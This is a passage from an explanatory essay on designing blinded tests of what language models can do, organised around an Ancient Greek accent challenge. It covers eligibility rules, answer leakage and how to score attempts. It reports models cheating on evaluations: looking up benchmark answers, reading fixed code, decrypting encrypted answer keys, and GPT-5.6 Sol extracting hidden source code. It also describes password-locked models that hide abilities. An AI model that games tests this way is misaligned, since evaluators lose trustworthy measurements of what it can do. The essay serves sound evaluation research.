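| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 |

The paper concludes that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models can correct them once they are given the location. The random restarts are just as important for designing a positive control. They achieved about 30 to 60% of the improvement that came from giving the true location, so much of a hint's apparent effect may come from trying again. Some random restarts will have hit the true mistake by chance, especially in shorter solutions. To measure what a pointed hint adds, an evaluator should also run the model with an equally long hint that points somewhere irrelevant.

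The claim that models can correct their mistakes when told the location was true only some of the time for PaLM 2. Most of its wrong answers stayed wrong even when it was given the correct location of the mistake.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests directly for knowledge that a model has but does not use. It places the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model must then continue, and keeps everything else the same. A model that corrects the mistake in the user's message must have the necessary knowledge, so its failure to correct the same mistake in its own reply cannot be due to ignorance.

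Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 28% when the mistake is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. The word contains no information about the problem, so it is a much cleaner form of help than a hint. But Tsui added it after wrong answers, so this result does not show how often it would make a model abandon a right one.

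He also trained one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the training is very unlikely to have taught it the mathematics it needed.

Models trained to reason before answering had a small blind spot or none, so the 64.5% does not describe the leading models of 2026. The accent mistakes also seem to be of a different kind. Participants in Filan's challenge pasted the model's answers into new conversations with Claude, so the mistakes appeared to be the user's, and Claude approved them there too. The back-translation suggests that the model has the knowledge, although Tsui's test alone would suggest that it might not. When one kind of help fails, the evaluator should try another before concluding that the model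 can't do the task.

More recent work finds that models still struggle to locate mistakes, at least in long tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps taken by AI agents that use tools. The best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that one early mistake causes others, and that recognizing a later step as wrong is easier than tracing the source.

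*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer or analysed scientific data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then asked six leading models to find the first mistake, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Filan's challenge. The best result was 26.8% on the software runs and 32.3% on the computer runs. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on labelled mistakes did better than all six, so the skill seems to depend more on training than on size.

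Their results also suggest that finding the mistake is not always the bottleneck. The software agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because of error messages and failed tests. The agents operating a computer noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. A positive control that tells the model where its mistake is may therefore not provide enough help in every kind of task.

### Planted mistakes and hidden abilities

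With a natural failure like Opus 4.6's, the evaluator has to argue that the model has the ability. Some researchers avoid this by hiding an ability themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The password is an ideal positive control because it unlocks the ability without containing any knowledge of the task.

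The researchers then tried to recover the ability without it. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough, even when they covered a narrower field than the ability itself. When there were no examples but somebody could judge the model's answers, training by reward often worked too, though less reliably. Both methods need somebody who can produce or recognise a good answer. An evaluator could use them for a positive control, but participants in a challenge like Filan's could not.

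*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared more techniques on two kinds of model with hidden abilities, one built to resist elicitation more strongly. The techniques were prompting, further training and activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only further training brought it out in the more resistant kind. Combining techniques appeared to help. The paper recommends further training wherever possible, since an evaluator who relied on prompting would have missed the ability on the programming task.

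These experiments show that a reasonable technique can fail to find an ability that a model has. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary models. The 2024 paper warns that locked models differ from models in which elicitation fails naturally. A locked model switches cleanly between doing the task and appearing unable to, depending on whether it is given the password. Opus 4.6 has no such built-in switch, and it got some accents right and others wrong in the same passage.

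Planted mistakes raise a similar doubt, and Tsui's study offers some evidence on it. When he presented mistakes that models had made themselves as the user's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower limit on how many of their own mistakes models knew enough to catch, since they could have missed the rest through either ignorance or another failure to use what they knew. He also says that the 64.5% comes from the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

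An evaluator can still reasonably plant mistakes to test a marker, because the marker has to catch any mistake the participants send in. But participants should start from a natural mistake. The accent mistakes survived requests to double-check. If Filan had instead put a wrong word into a correct passage, such a request would probably have removed it, because Opus 4.6 mostly chose the right words anyway.

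## Who may take part, and who must be kept out?

A known-error baseline works only if the participants cannot find its mistakes. Someone with a year of Ancient Greek could probably see the wrong accents in Opus 4.6's answer and correct the model as Filan did. The evaluator therefore has to decide which kinds of knowledge disqualify a person, and then find out who has them. The second task is harder because ignorance is much more difficult to prove than knowledge.

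### What a participant must not know

Four kinds of knowledge can spoil a blinded test, and a person can have some of them without the others. Filan's rules in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* treated them differently:

| What the participant knows | What this makes possible | Filan's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Checking the model's work and asking pointed questions about it | Excluded anyone who had studied Ancient or Modern Greek or spoke Modern Greek natively |
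| The answer | Telling it to the model, or stopping when it appears | Called telling the model cheating, but did not exclude the person |
| The model's particular mistakes | Directing the model to them | Excluded anyone who knew them for some other reason |
| How often others fail | Distrusting the obvious answer | Did not exclude the person, but called telling the model "somewhat cheating" |

The rules did not mention people who knew the answer but did not know Greek, such as a student with a copy of the answer key. Once such a person compared the model's output with the key, they would know its mistakes, and the rule about mistakes would exclude them. It would have been simpler to exclude these people explicitly.

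Filan's rule about the subject was broad. Excluding only people who know how Greek accents change before another word would have let in more participants, but it would also have revealed to every reader what the model got wrong. An eligibility rule can be a hint, so the evaluator may have to exclude everyone who knows a subject to hide one part of it. There was also good reason to exclude native speakers of Modern Greek, because the modern language still adds a second accent to words like γράμματα before a short word such as "my", and a native speaker might have noticed that it was missing from the model's answer. The rule still let in people with related knowledge, such as linguists who have never studied Greek but may well know what an enclitic is.

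In some tests, participants must know the subject but not the answer. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compares experts with language models on BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience. Each question shows two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with altered results, and asks which is the original. The researchers wanted neuroscientists to take part, but not to answer questions about papers they had already read.

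The hardest thing to keep from participants is the knowledge that other people have failed. Anyone who sees a public challenge can infer that the model's ordinary answer is wrong, since otherwise there would be no challenge. One of Filan's participants pasted in the exercise, got an answer that other copies of Claude approved, and still had doubts because "seeing other people fail is worrying". Filan's participants failed despite having a warning that the users they represented, people doing real homework with Opus 4.6, would not have had.

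To remove this advantage, an evaluator could privately give each participant several exercises, including some that the model gets right by default. Participants would not know which answers needed changing, and anyone who assumed they were all wrong would risk changing correct ones.

Explaining the model's mistakes after a test also leaves fewer suitable participants for later tests of the same kind. In his *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Filan says he would be excited to see similar challenges in other languages, or with another piece of Ancient Greek. But anyone who has read the retrospective knows to look at the accents, and would be a poor participant in a second Greek challenge that relied on them.

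### Learning the subject during the attempt

Filan allowed participants to learn Greek from Claude but from nothing else, so eligibility depends on both how much Greek a person knows and where they learned it. This rule is reasonable, since people who rely on a model in an unfamiliar subject could also learn the subject from the model.

But the ruling is somewhat inconsistent with the rest of the rules. Someone who had learned Greek from Opus 4.6 in the month before the challenge would have got their knowledge from the same source, yet the rules would exclude them for having studied Ancient Greek.

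Letting participants paste textbooks into the prompt causes a more serious problem. A participant could give Claude a textbook and then ask for lessons based on it. Filan allowed both steps, but together they come close to learning Greek from a book written by a person, which he prohibited. A success would then show that Opus 4.6 can pass on the contents of a textbook, but would be much weaker evidence of the Greek it already knew. An evaluator who cares about this difference should let participants paste in textbooks or take lessons from the model, but not both.

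It would also be hard to tell whether a participant had used other sources, because a transcript records their lessons with Claude but not, for example, a grammar book they consulted.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that dealt with a similar problem on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working through a series of biology tasks without human guidance. About half could use language models as well as the web, while the others had only the web. Everyone had to learn the subject along the way, so the researchers controlled where the learning took place. Participants worked in four-hour sessions. The researchers supplied their laptops and phones, used software to record their use of the web and the models, and prohibited them from studying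 the subject at home.

That last rule still depended on honesty, as did the ban on AI tools for the group with only the web. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in that group said they had occasionally used AI. The researchers repeated the analysis without them and reached the same conclusions. Filan could not have run a similar check, because there was only one winner and excluding that doubtful case would have left no result.

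### Ways of checking

Filan relied on people to say whether they were eligible. This requires no extra work, and it works for honest people who understand the question. However, "studied" is vague, and may or may not include two weeks with a language app, or a school course thirty years ago from which the person remembers only the alphabet.

Questions about experience are more precise when they ask about courses, jobs or hours of practice. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with enough English to follow written instructions and no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three laboratory techniques. Participants also had to be available for the whole study, complete safety training and accept random assignment to a group.

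The rule was precise, but it limited practical experience and not knowledge of biology, so half of the participants came from biological fields. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less, so most were beginners, but some must have known a fair amount of theory. The rule suited a test of practical work, but it would have been a poor model for Filan, whose exercise requires only book knowledge.

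The models made no detectable difference to the trial's main outcome, completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%). Both rates were far below what the researchers had planned for, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced, so its figures are out of date, but it remains a useful example of how to define a novice.

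Another approach is to recruit capable people from outside the relevant field. David Rein and colleagues did this in 2023 when they built GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and skilled people from other fields tried to answer them with full access to the web. They spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the question's field got 65%.

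A lack of ability or effort probably doesn't explain the validators' low score. Recruiting experts from another field would also suit a blinded elicitation test. For a Greek exercise, an evaluator could recruit physicists, who are used to hard problems but mostly don't know Greek. This works less well where fields overlap, as physics and chemistry do.

General ability matters even among novices. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people in the web-only group with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at the second task. An evaluator comparing two groups therefore needs to do more than check that neither knows the subject. Random assignment, which Hong and colleagues used, is the usual way to balance such differences.

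A pre-test seems more objective than asking people about themselves, but anyone can get questions wrong on purpose. A pre-test is good at keeping out people who lack knowledge, as a study of experts requires, but much worse at keeping out people who want to hide what they know.

The second weakness is that people can learn something from the pre-test questions that helps them on the test itself. A pre-test that asked when an acute accent becomes a grave would give away Filan's secret. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) studied how people respond to misleading instructions. They avoided this kind of influence by giving each person a single test question first, then four questions that checked whether the person could do such tasks at all.

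Their small pilot study suggests that the order of questions can change what people think they are supposed to look for, even when nobody gives feedback. The researchers asked students to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and every sentence was. After answering "yes" repeatedly, participants began to doubt that the question was really about grammar and started to consider whether the sentences were also true.

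Putting the pre-test last would not have worked for Filan, because he let people learn Greek during the attempt. A participant who did well afterwards might have already known Greek or might have learned it from Claude. He could instead have asked a few questions beforehand about Greek unrelated to the exercise, such as the meanings of common words. This would have caught people who had misunderstood the rule, but not those prepared to lie.

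Luo and colleagues checked for prior knowledge of the studies one question at a time. Each participant answered nine test questions and said after each one whether they had come across the study before. The researchers dropped an answer if the participant said they had, or if they answered in less than five seconds, and kept the rest. Dropping single answers loses much less data than excluding the whole person, but it requires a test with many separate questions. The check also misses anyone who once read the abstract, forgot having done so, and still found the right version more familiar.

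The researchers excluded 31 of their 202 recruits for failing at least one of two catch trials, never moving the sliders for rating their confidence and expertise, or admitting to cheating. Catch trials, which are questions an attentive person should get right, help to find careless participants. But failing one doesn't suggest that someone has information they shouldn't, and a cheat who pays attention will pass.

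The remaining 171 experts chose the original abstract 63.4% of the time. The models averaged 81.4%, though this figure is dated because the main models came out in 2022 and 2023. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% of self-rated expertise for that question raised the human score to just 66.2%. People may be poor judges of what they know, or expertise in a topic may not help much in predicting its results. Either way, self-rated knowledge may not separate people who could solve a task from those who couldn't.

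### When someone slips through

Even a fairly reliable check will probably fail at least once if enough people take part. Suppose 20 people enter a challenge, and each has an independent 5% chance of being ineligible but passing a self-report screen, either by lying or by misunderstanding the rule. The chance that at least one such person gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 40 people, it rises to 87%. If each person's chance is 1% instead of 5%, the figure for 20 people falls to 18%.

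Imperfect screening need not ruin the test. An undetected Greek scholar among Filan's participants would have made a correct answer from Opus 4.6 more likely, so imperfect screening cannot explain why nobody got one. It casts much more doubt on a success. Suppose that 5% of entrants are ineligible and half of them succeed, while only 2% of eligible entrants do. Then 2.5% of all entrants are ineligible and succeed, and 1.9% are eligible and succeed, so a randomly chosen winner has about a 57% chance of being ineligible.

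It makes sense, then, to check winners most carefully, as Filan did with the earlier of his two correct submissions. But an evaluator who wants to report a success rate should ask everyone the same questions. An evaluator who questions only the winners will remove ineligible people from the total only when they succeed, which makes the success rate look too low.

Dropouts can also distort the rate. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. They also reported a separate analysis of the 128 who attended regularly. Filan could count only the people who sent him something, so he couldn't know how many others had tried the exercise and given up.

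### What a prize changes

Filan's $100 prize attracted more attempts, but it also gave people a reason to be less than honest about their eligibility. Only an eligible winner could collect the money, so anyone with a correct answer had a reason to deny having studied Greek, just when Filan most needed the truth. Outright lying is probably less of a danger than doubtful cases. Someone who once spent a few weeks on Greek might easily decide, after finding the correct answer, that it hardly counted as studying.

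The other part of the prize was an introductory Greek textbook. This was a slightly odd prize for people who must not know any Greek, because it appeals to those interested in the language, though it is least useful to those who have already learned it.

The other studies paid people differently:

- Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. People who failed every task still earned money for their time, and those who withdrew kept what they had earned.
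- Webson and colleagues paid 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer, so a person who got all five questions right doubled their pay. The researchers still had to exclude 93 people, out of 597 responses, for finishing too quickly.
- Luo and colleagues recruited through social media and an email newsletter, and reported no payment. They asked about cheating at the end, after telling participants which questions they had got right. Nobody stood to lose any money by confessing.

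None of these studies varied the reward, so they cannot show how much a prize affects honesty, but they do suggest some precautions. The evaluator can pay for time or for a complete transcript as well as for success, and can ask about eligibility before giving the verdict, when participants don't yet know whether an honest answer might lose them the prize. The $50 Filan offered for the Opus 4.7 solution likewise rewarded useful information rather than a valid win.

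Rewards also affect who volunteers. Filan posted his challenge on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers follow AI closely, so his first participants were probably curious and more experienced with language models than most people. A cash prize attracts some people who care more about the money than the question. An eight-week trial with four-hour sessions on weekdays attracts people with free time in the summer, and 81% of Hong and colleagues' participants were undergraduates. One group's success rate may not carry over to the others.

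### Does excluding experts hide what a model can do?

Excluding people who know the subject may lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capabilities, because skilled users may get far more from it than novices can. This matters particularly when the evaluator is worried about misuse, since a person trying to do harm may well be an expert.

Hong and colleagues make a similar argument about their own trial. They write that experts can tell when a model is wrong and can ask more precise questions, whereas novices may not recognise a bad answer or know how to follow it up. Some of their data fit this explanation. On one task, participants with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models had often given wrong recommendations, which the novices were poorly equipped to filter out.

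The researchers also think that more practice with models might have helped, since participants had only four hours of training in using them, but the evidence for this is thin. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did not do significantly better, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a sizeable benefit. The trial included no experts, so it could not measure how much better experts would have done. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

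A test with novices measures what people can get from a model when they cannot check its work, while a test with experts measures what the model and a knowledgeable person can achieve together. A good result with experts may therefore be due in large part to the person. If Filan had admitted classicists, they could have filled in the gaps without any model, and a correct passage would have been almost no evidence of what Opus 4.6 can do.

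A test with experts therefore needs an additional comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well the two do together. They call the ratio of the joint result to the people's own result "uplift". Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time alone and 20% with a model, while experts succeed 60% of the time alone and 90% with it. The uplift is 4 for the novices and 1.5 for the experts. An evaluator who reported only this ratio could make the model look less useful to experts than to novices, even though the experts succeed far more often with it and gain twice as many percentage points.

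A test like Filan's excludes people who know Greek, so participants would almost certainly fail the exercise without help. The known-error baseline shows that the model also fails alone. If the two then succeed together, the participant's knowledge of Greek cannot be the reason. If experts take part, the evaluator can no longer assume that people would fail without the model, and has to measure how well they do alone.

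The objection also treats knowledge of the subject and skill with models as one skill, though a test can separate them. Filan excluded only people who knew the subject. Greenblatt, who knew enough about models to build his own orchestrator, was free to take part. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance how familiar participants are with the model and, where possible, to vary that familiarity. For Filan's exercise, that could mean comparing experienced prompt writers with beginners, where nobody in either group knows Greek.

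Knowing what to ask is harder to classify. If experienced prompt writers who can't read Greek come up with Filan's idea of translating the passage into English and back, it is a skill in using models, and a blinded test can measure it. If only people who read Greek come up with it, the experts' advantage comes from knowing the subject, which the test has to keep out.

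## What makes a task or an attempt ineligible?

A participant who knows no Greek and has never seen the answer key can still submit someone else's correct answer, whether the model finds it on a web page or the participant copies it from another entrant. Screening participants doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator also needs rules about tasks and attempts. A task is ineligible if the model or the participants could already access the answer when the test began. An attempt should not count if the model or the participant obtained the answer, or too much information about it, during the attempt.

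### Answers in the training data

A model's training data may include a published task and its solution. SWE-bench Verified had this weakness from the start. In each of its 500 problems, a model must repair a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the repair is graded with tests the model can't see. The projects' programmers had already published fixes for these faults before the benchmark was built.

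OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the tests reject correct fixes, and models have seen some of the solutions.

OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details of the repair that did not matter, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name. OpenAI chose these 138 problems because o3 struggled with them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems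 they found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

For the second, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, trying different prompts over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the correct repair while it asked, so it could have given hints. OpenAI therefore had another model check the strongest cases for them.

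One published example shows why this was necessary. The prompt revealed that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, so a programmer could guess half of the repair. GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, as the original programmers had. The prompt did not mention passwords, so that check is better evidence of memorization.

The two faults make each other worse, because a test that requires an unstated name fails a model that solves the problem on its own and passes one that remembers the published fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned when the software's developers had added the required feature. OpenAI gives no figure for how much memory raised the scores overall.

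Memorisation can also undermine an elicitation test, though less obviously. Suppose Opus 4.6 had memorised the key to Filan's textbook. A participant who got the model to recall the key would have obtained a correct passage without outside help, as the challenge required, but the same prompts might be useless for a task that nobody has solved before. Filan's back-translation would also be weaker evidence that the model can accent Greek, because the model might have been recalling the printed passage.

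To avoid testing a model on answers it saw in training, evaluators usually keep the answers unpublished or write tasks after the model's training data ends. OpenAI also recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique lines of text that mark a file to be left out of training. A canary string works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the file keeps the string in it.

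Filan said that the answers to his exercise weren't online, but they could have reached the model through a scanned book, and he couldn't inspect Anthropic's training data. A newly written task avoids that risk at first, unless it closely resembles an old one. But later models may be trained on the correct answers that people posted in April 2026.

### Answers found during the run

A model can find the solution to a task while working on it, even if the task is newer than the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. Its staff searched the records of earlier tests and found that models had looked up published walkthroughs of security puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair, which already contained the fix. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also reports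 that the company Scale AI had caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions.

Blocking the web is the obvious defence, but some tasks need web access. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in security tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. Blocking the web also doesn't remove answers already inside the test environment. CAISI discovered that one of its configuration files accidentally contained a solution and that models had found it.

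Encrypting a benchmark's answers does not protect them if the key is public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports such a case, in which the model decrypted the answers.

Participants can search too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to models raised accuracy by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio.

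The researchers gave each benchmark a code name, recorded model use on the study's platform, and withheld the unpublished answers from the staff who collected the data. They told participants without models to use Google's plain web results, because the ordinary results page can include an AI-written answer.

Even so, a few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more for the other benchmarks. Participants could find very few LAB-Bench questions, so the researchers continued with it and asked them not to look at the answers. They trusted people to comply mainly because they paid most participants in this part of the study by the hour, regardless of score.

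Stopping early after a leak limits contamination but does not remove it from the answers already collected. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. On most of the other benchmarks with comparable data, the best model alone did better than the novices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful for open-ended questions, but leaked answers could also explain the result. Both groups of novices could search the web, so the leak is less of a problem for the comparison between them.

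Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through data collection, and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results, although with so few users they could have missed one. Adding the model was reasonable because the study was about what novices could do with whatever models were available. Filan's challenge was about one particular model, so the release of Opus 4.7 harmed it much more.

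### Answers from other participants

Many people posted their attempts in the comments on Filan's post. Greenblatt told his agents not to read those comments, but the agents still had a tool that could fetch them. Removing that function would have been safer.

Even wrong answers in the thread could help a participant. The Gemini answer differs from those with eleven wrong accents in ten words, and only in the accents. By comparing them, a participant who knows no Greek could discover the hidden difficulty. The comparison wouldn't show which version is right, and a majority vote would favour the wrong one. But at least one answer in the thread has every accent right, so a participant could have copied it.

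Private submission would have closed this route, though entrants could still have compared notes elsewhere. The evaluator can also leak information, as Filan did in a small way when he linked to a failed attempt. Private submission also prevents outsiders from checking the marking. The evaluator can remedy this by publishing all the attempts after the test, but then the task can't be used again.

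While the answer is secret, participants also have to trust the evaluator not to change it. A cryptographic hash removes the need for this trust. It is a short string that a program computes from a text, and changing even one accent in the text produces a completely different hash. The evaluator publishes the hash at the start and the answer at the end, and anyone can check that they match. The hash does not show that the answer was correct.

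A plain hash can also reveal the answer when there are few possibilities. A participant who suspected the accents and tried two versions of each of the 24 gaps would have 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations to check. An ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the answer before hashing it, and disclosing the string only at the end.

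Computers can store the same accented Greek letter in more than one way, so two passages that look identical may have different hashes. The evaluator should therefore release the exact file eventually.

### Which aids to allow

The participant can also leak information to the model through the prompt. Filan let participants include any number of textbooks but discouraged them from including success rates. If the amount of information is what matters, he discouraged the wrong one, because a textbook can explain the accent rules that Opus 4.6 failed to apply, while "most people get this wrong" contains no information about Greek.

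The line makes more sense as a rule about where the information comes from. Filan asked participants to imagine that they had just come across the task. Someone in that position could buy a textbook but would not know how other people had done, or that a particular answer was wrong. On this reading, a prompt may contain anything an ordinary user could find without the evaluator's help, except the answer itself.

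That is a principled rule for testing whether people can get work done that they cannot check, but it is less suitable for testing what Opus 4.6 can answer without a textbook.

The rule also has to cover how participants choose what to paste. In *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, Filan imagines a follow-up test on a private exercise and says that pasting the accent rules into the prompt would be cheating, even though those rules appear in the textbooks he allowed. Presumably this is because someone who pastes just the relevant page already knows what the model gets wrong. An evaluator could require participants to paste whole books, or to explain how they found a particular passage.

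Filan allowed the use of every Ancient Greek textbook, which, taken literally, included the one that contains the exercise and any published answer key. Not naming the book made it harder to find, but he should have excluded it explicitly.

His restriction on success rates is hard to enforce because anyone might tell a model that an exercise is harder than it looks, and the transcript would not show whether they were guessing or had read the thread. A public challenge already implies that the default answer is wrong, so it would be simpler to let all participants tell the model this and to report that they knew it.

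CAISI recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce, and no others. In one security test, it had told models to use only the information provided, even though its staff thought it reasonable for models to download and inspect the software they were attacking. The new rule allows this but forbids looking up more information about the particular flaw.

By that standard, Filan's "somewhat cheating" is a poor rule because participants can't tell whether it would disqualify an attempt. He expected "annoying judgement calls" about cheating in any follow-up test.

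An aid that everyone may use can still change the result. For one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the novices the published paper the task was based on. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that models would have helped more if participants had needed to find the paper themselves.

### How to count an attempt that breaks the rules

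Models break rules too, and how the evaluator treats those runs can greatly change the result. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

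METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR reports three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
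|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have succeeded honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Finding a shortcut is part of the ability |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR also thinks prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. To judge the model's overall ability, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

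The three rules can give different success rates for the same attempts. Suppose a model tries a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails twice and cheats successfully four times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if they count as successes.

None of these rules shows what the model would have done without the shortcut, but the evaluator can find out by removing the leak and running the task again. Anthropic did this when it corrected its published results for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the benchmark with the badly protected answers. An improved check had flagged 11 solutions that several copies of the model, working together, had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, the model still answered 8 correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.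 The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.87 percentage points instead of 0.24.

For a single copy of the model, Anthropic marked three flagged solutions as wrong, which took less work than the alternative. Its original check had missed all three, which shows that a rule about violations can only be applied to those the evaluator finds.

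It also matters who broke the rule. If an agent reads the comments after the participant told it not to, the participant has done nothing wrong, but the agent's answer still can't count. The evaluator can let the participant run the same prompt again with the comments blocked. If the participant has seen the answer, running the prompt again won't help, because they can't forget what they saw.

### What to settle before the first attempt

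Filan's rules specified which model had to produce the answer, but not whether another model could check it. If Opus 4.7 had checked the answer, the knowledge of what to fix would not have come from Opus 4.6.

Settings need the same care. One of Filan's participants mentioned a standing prompt that treated the model as a "trusted collaborator", which would have affected every attempt. The scaffold matters too, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that its scaffold changed significantly in February 2026. CAISI ran that benchmark with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts.

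For an exercise like Filan's, the evaluator could publish rules such as these:

- **Model:** Claude Opus 4.6 must produce the answer, and no other language model may write, check or compare answers. This rule stays in force if Anthropic releases a new model.
- **Settings:** Extended thinking stays on, with the same reasoning budget for everyone. Participants must turn off saved memories and include any standing instructions in the transcript.
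- **Tools:** The model may run Python but may not search the web. Participants may paste in complete textbooks, except the one that contains the exercise.
- **Violations:** If the model breaks a rule by itself, the attempt does not count and the participant may repeat it with the leak closed. A participant who sees the answer or a list of the mistakes must withdraw. The evaluator will report how many attempts did not count and why.

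## How many tries are allowed, and how much does each verdict reveal?

Even if everyone keeps to rules like these, the evaluator gives away a little information with every verdict. Filan set no limit on tries and asked people not to use his verdicts to work towards the answer, but a participant who fails will naturally submit something different next time.

### What "wrong" tells a participant

Suppose a participant may submit five answers and stops at the first success. The six possible outcomes are success on any one of the five tries, or five failures. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the verdicts reveal at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. By comparison, picking out the right passage in Filan's exercise would take 24 bits even if each of its 24 gaps had only two plausible accentuations.

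But 2.6 bits may be enough for the participant to pass. Someone who has got five different passages from the model, one of them correct, can submit all five and pass without knowing which is right. With only one try, they would have to guess, and would pass one time in five. The result still has some value because the model did produce the correct passage, but the evaluator picked it out. A person using Opus 4.6 for real homework would have no way to choose between the five passages.

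Telling a participant how many words are wrong reveals far more than saying only "right" or "wrong". The known-error baseline makes this count easy to report, but a participant who had it could change one accent at a time and keep each change that lowered it. With two versions of each gap, this would find the right passage in at most 25 submissions, one for the starting answer and one for each gap. With only "right" or "wrong", the participant might need almost 17 million. The evaluator should therefore record the number of mistakes but not disclose it until the test is over.

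A limit on each person's tries doesn't limit what they can learn if the evaluator gives verdicts in public. Anyone reading Filan's thread could, without using a try, rule out the answers that had already failed there.

### Many people trying once

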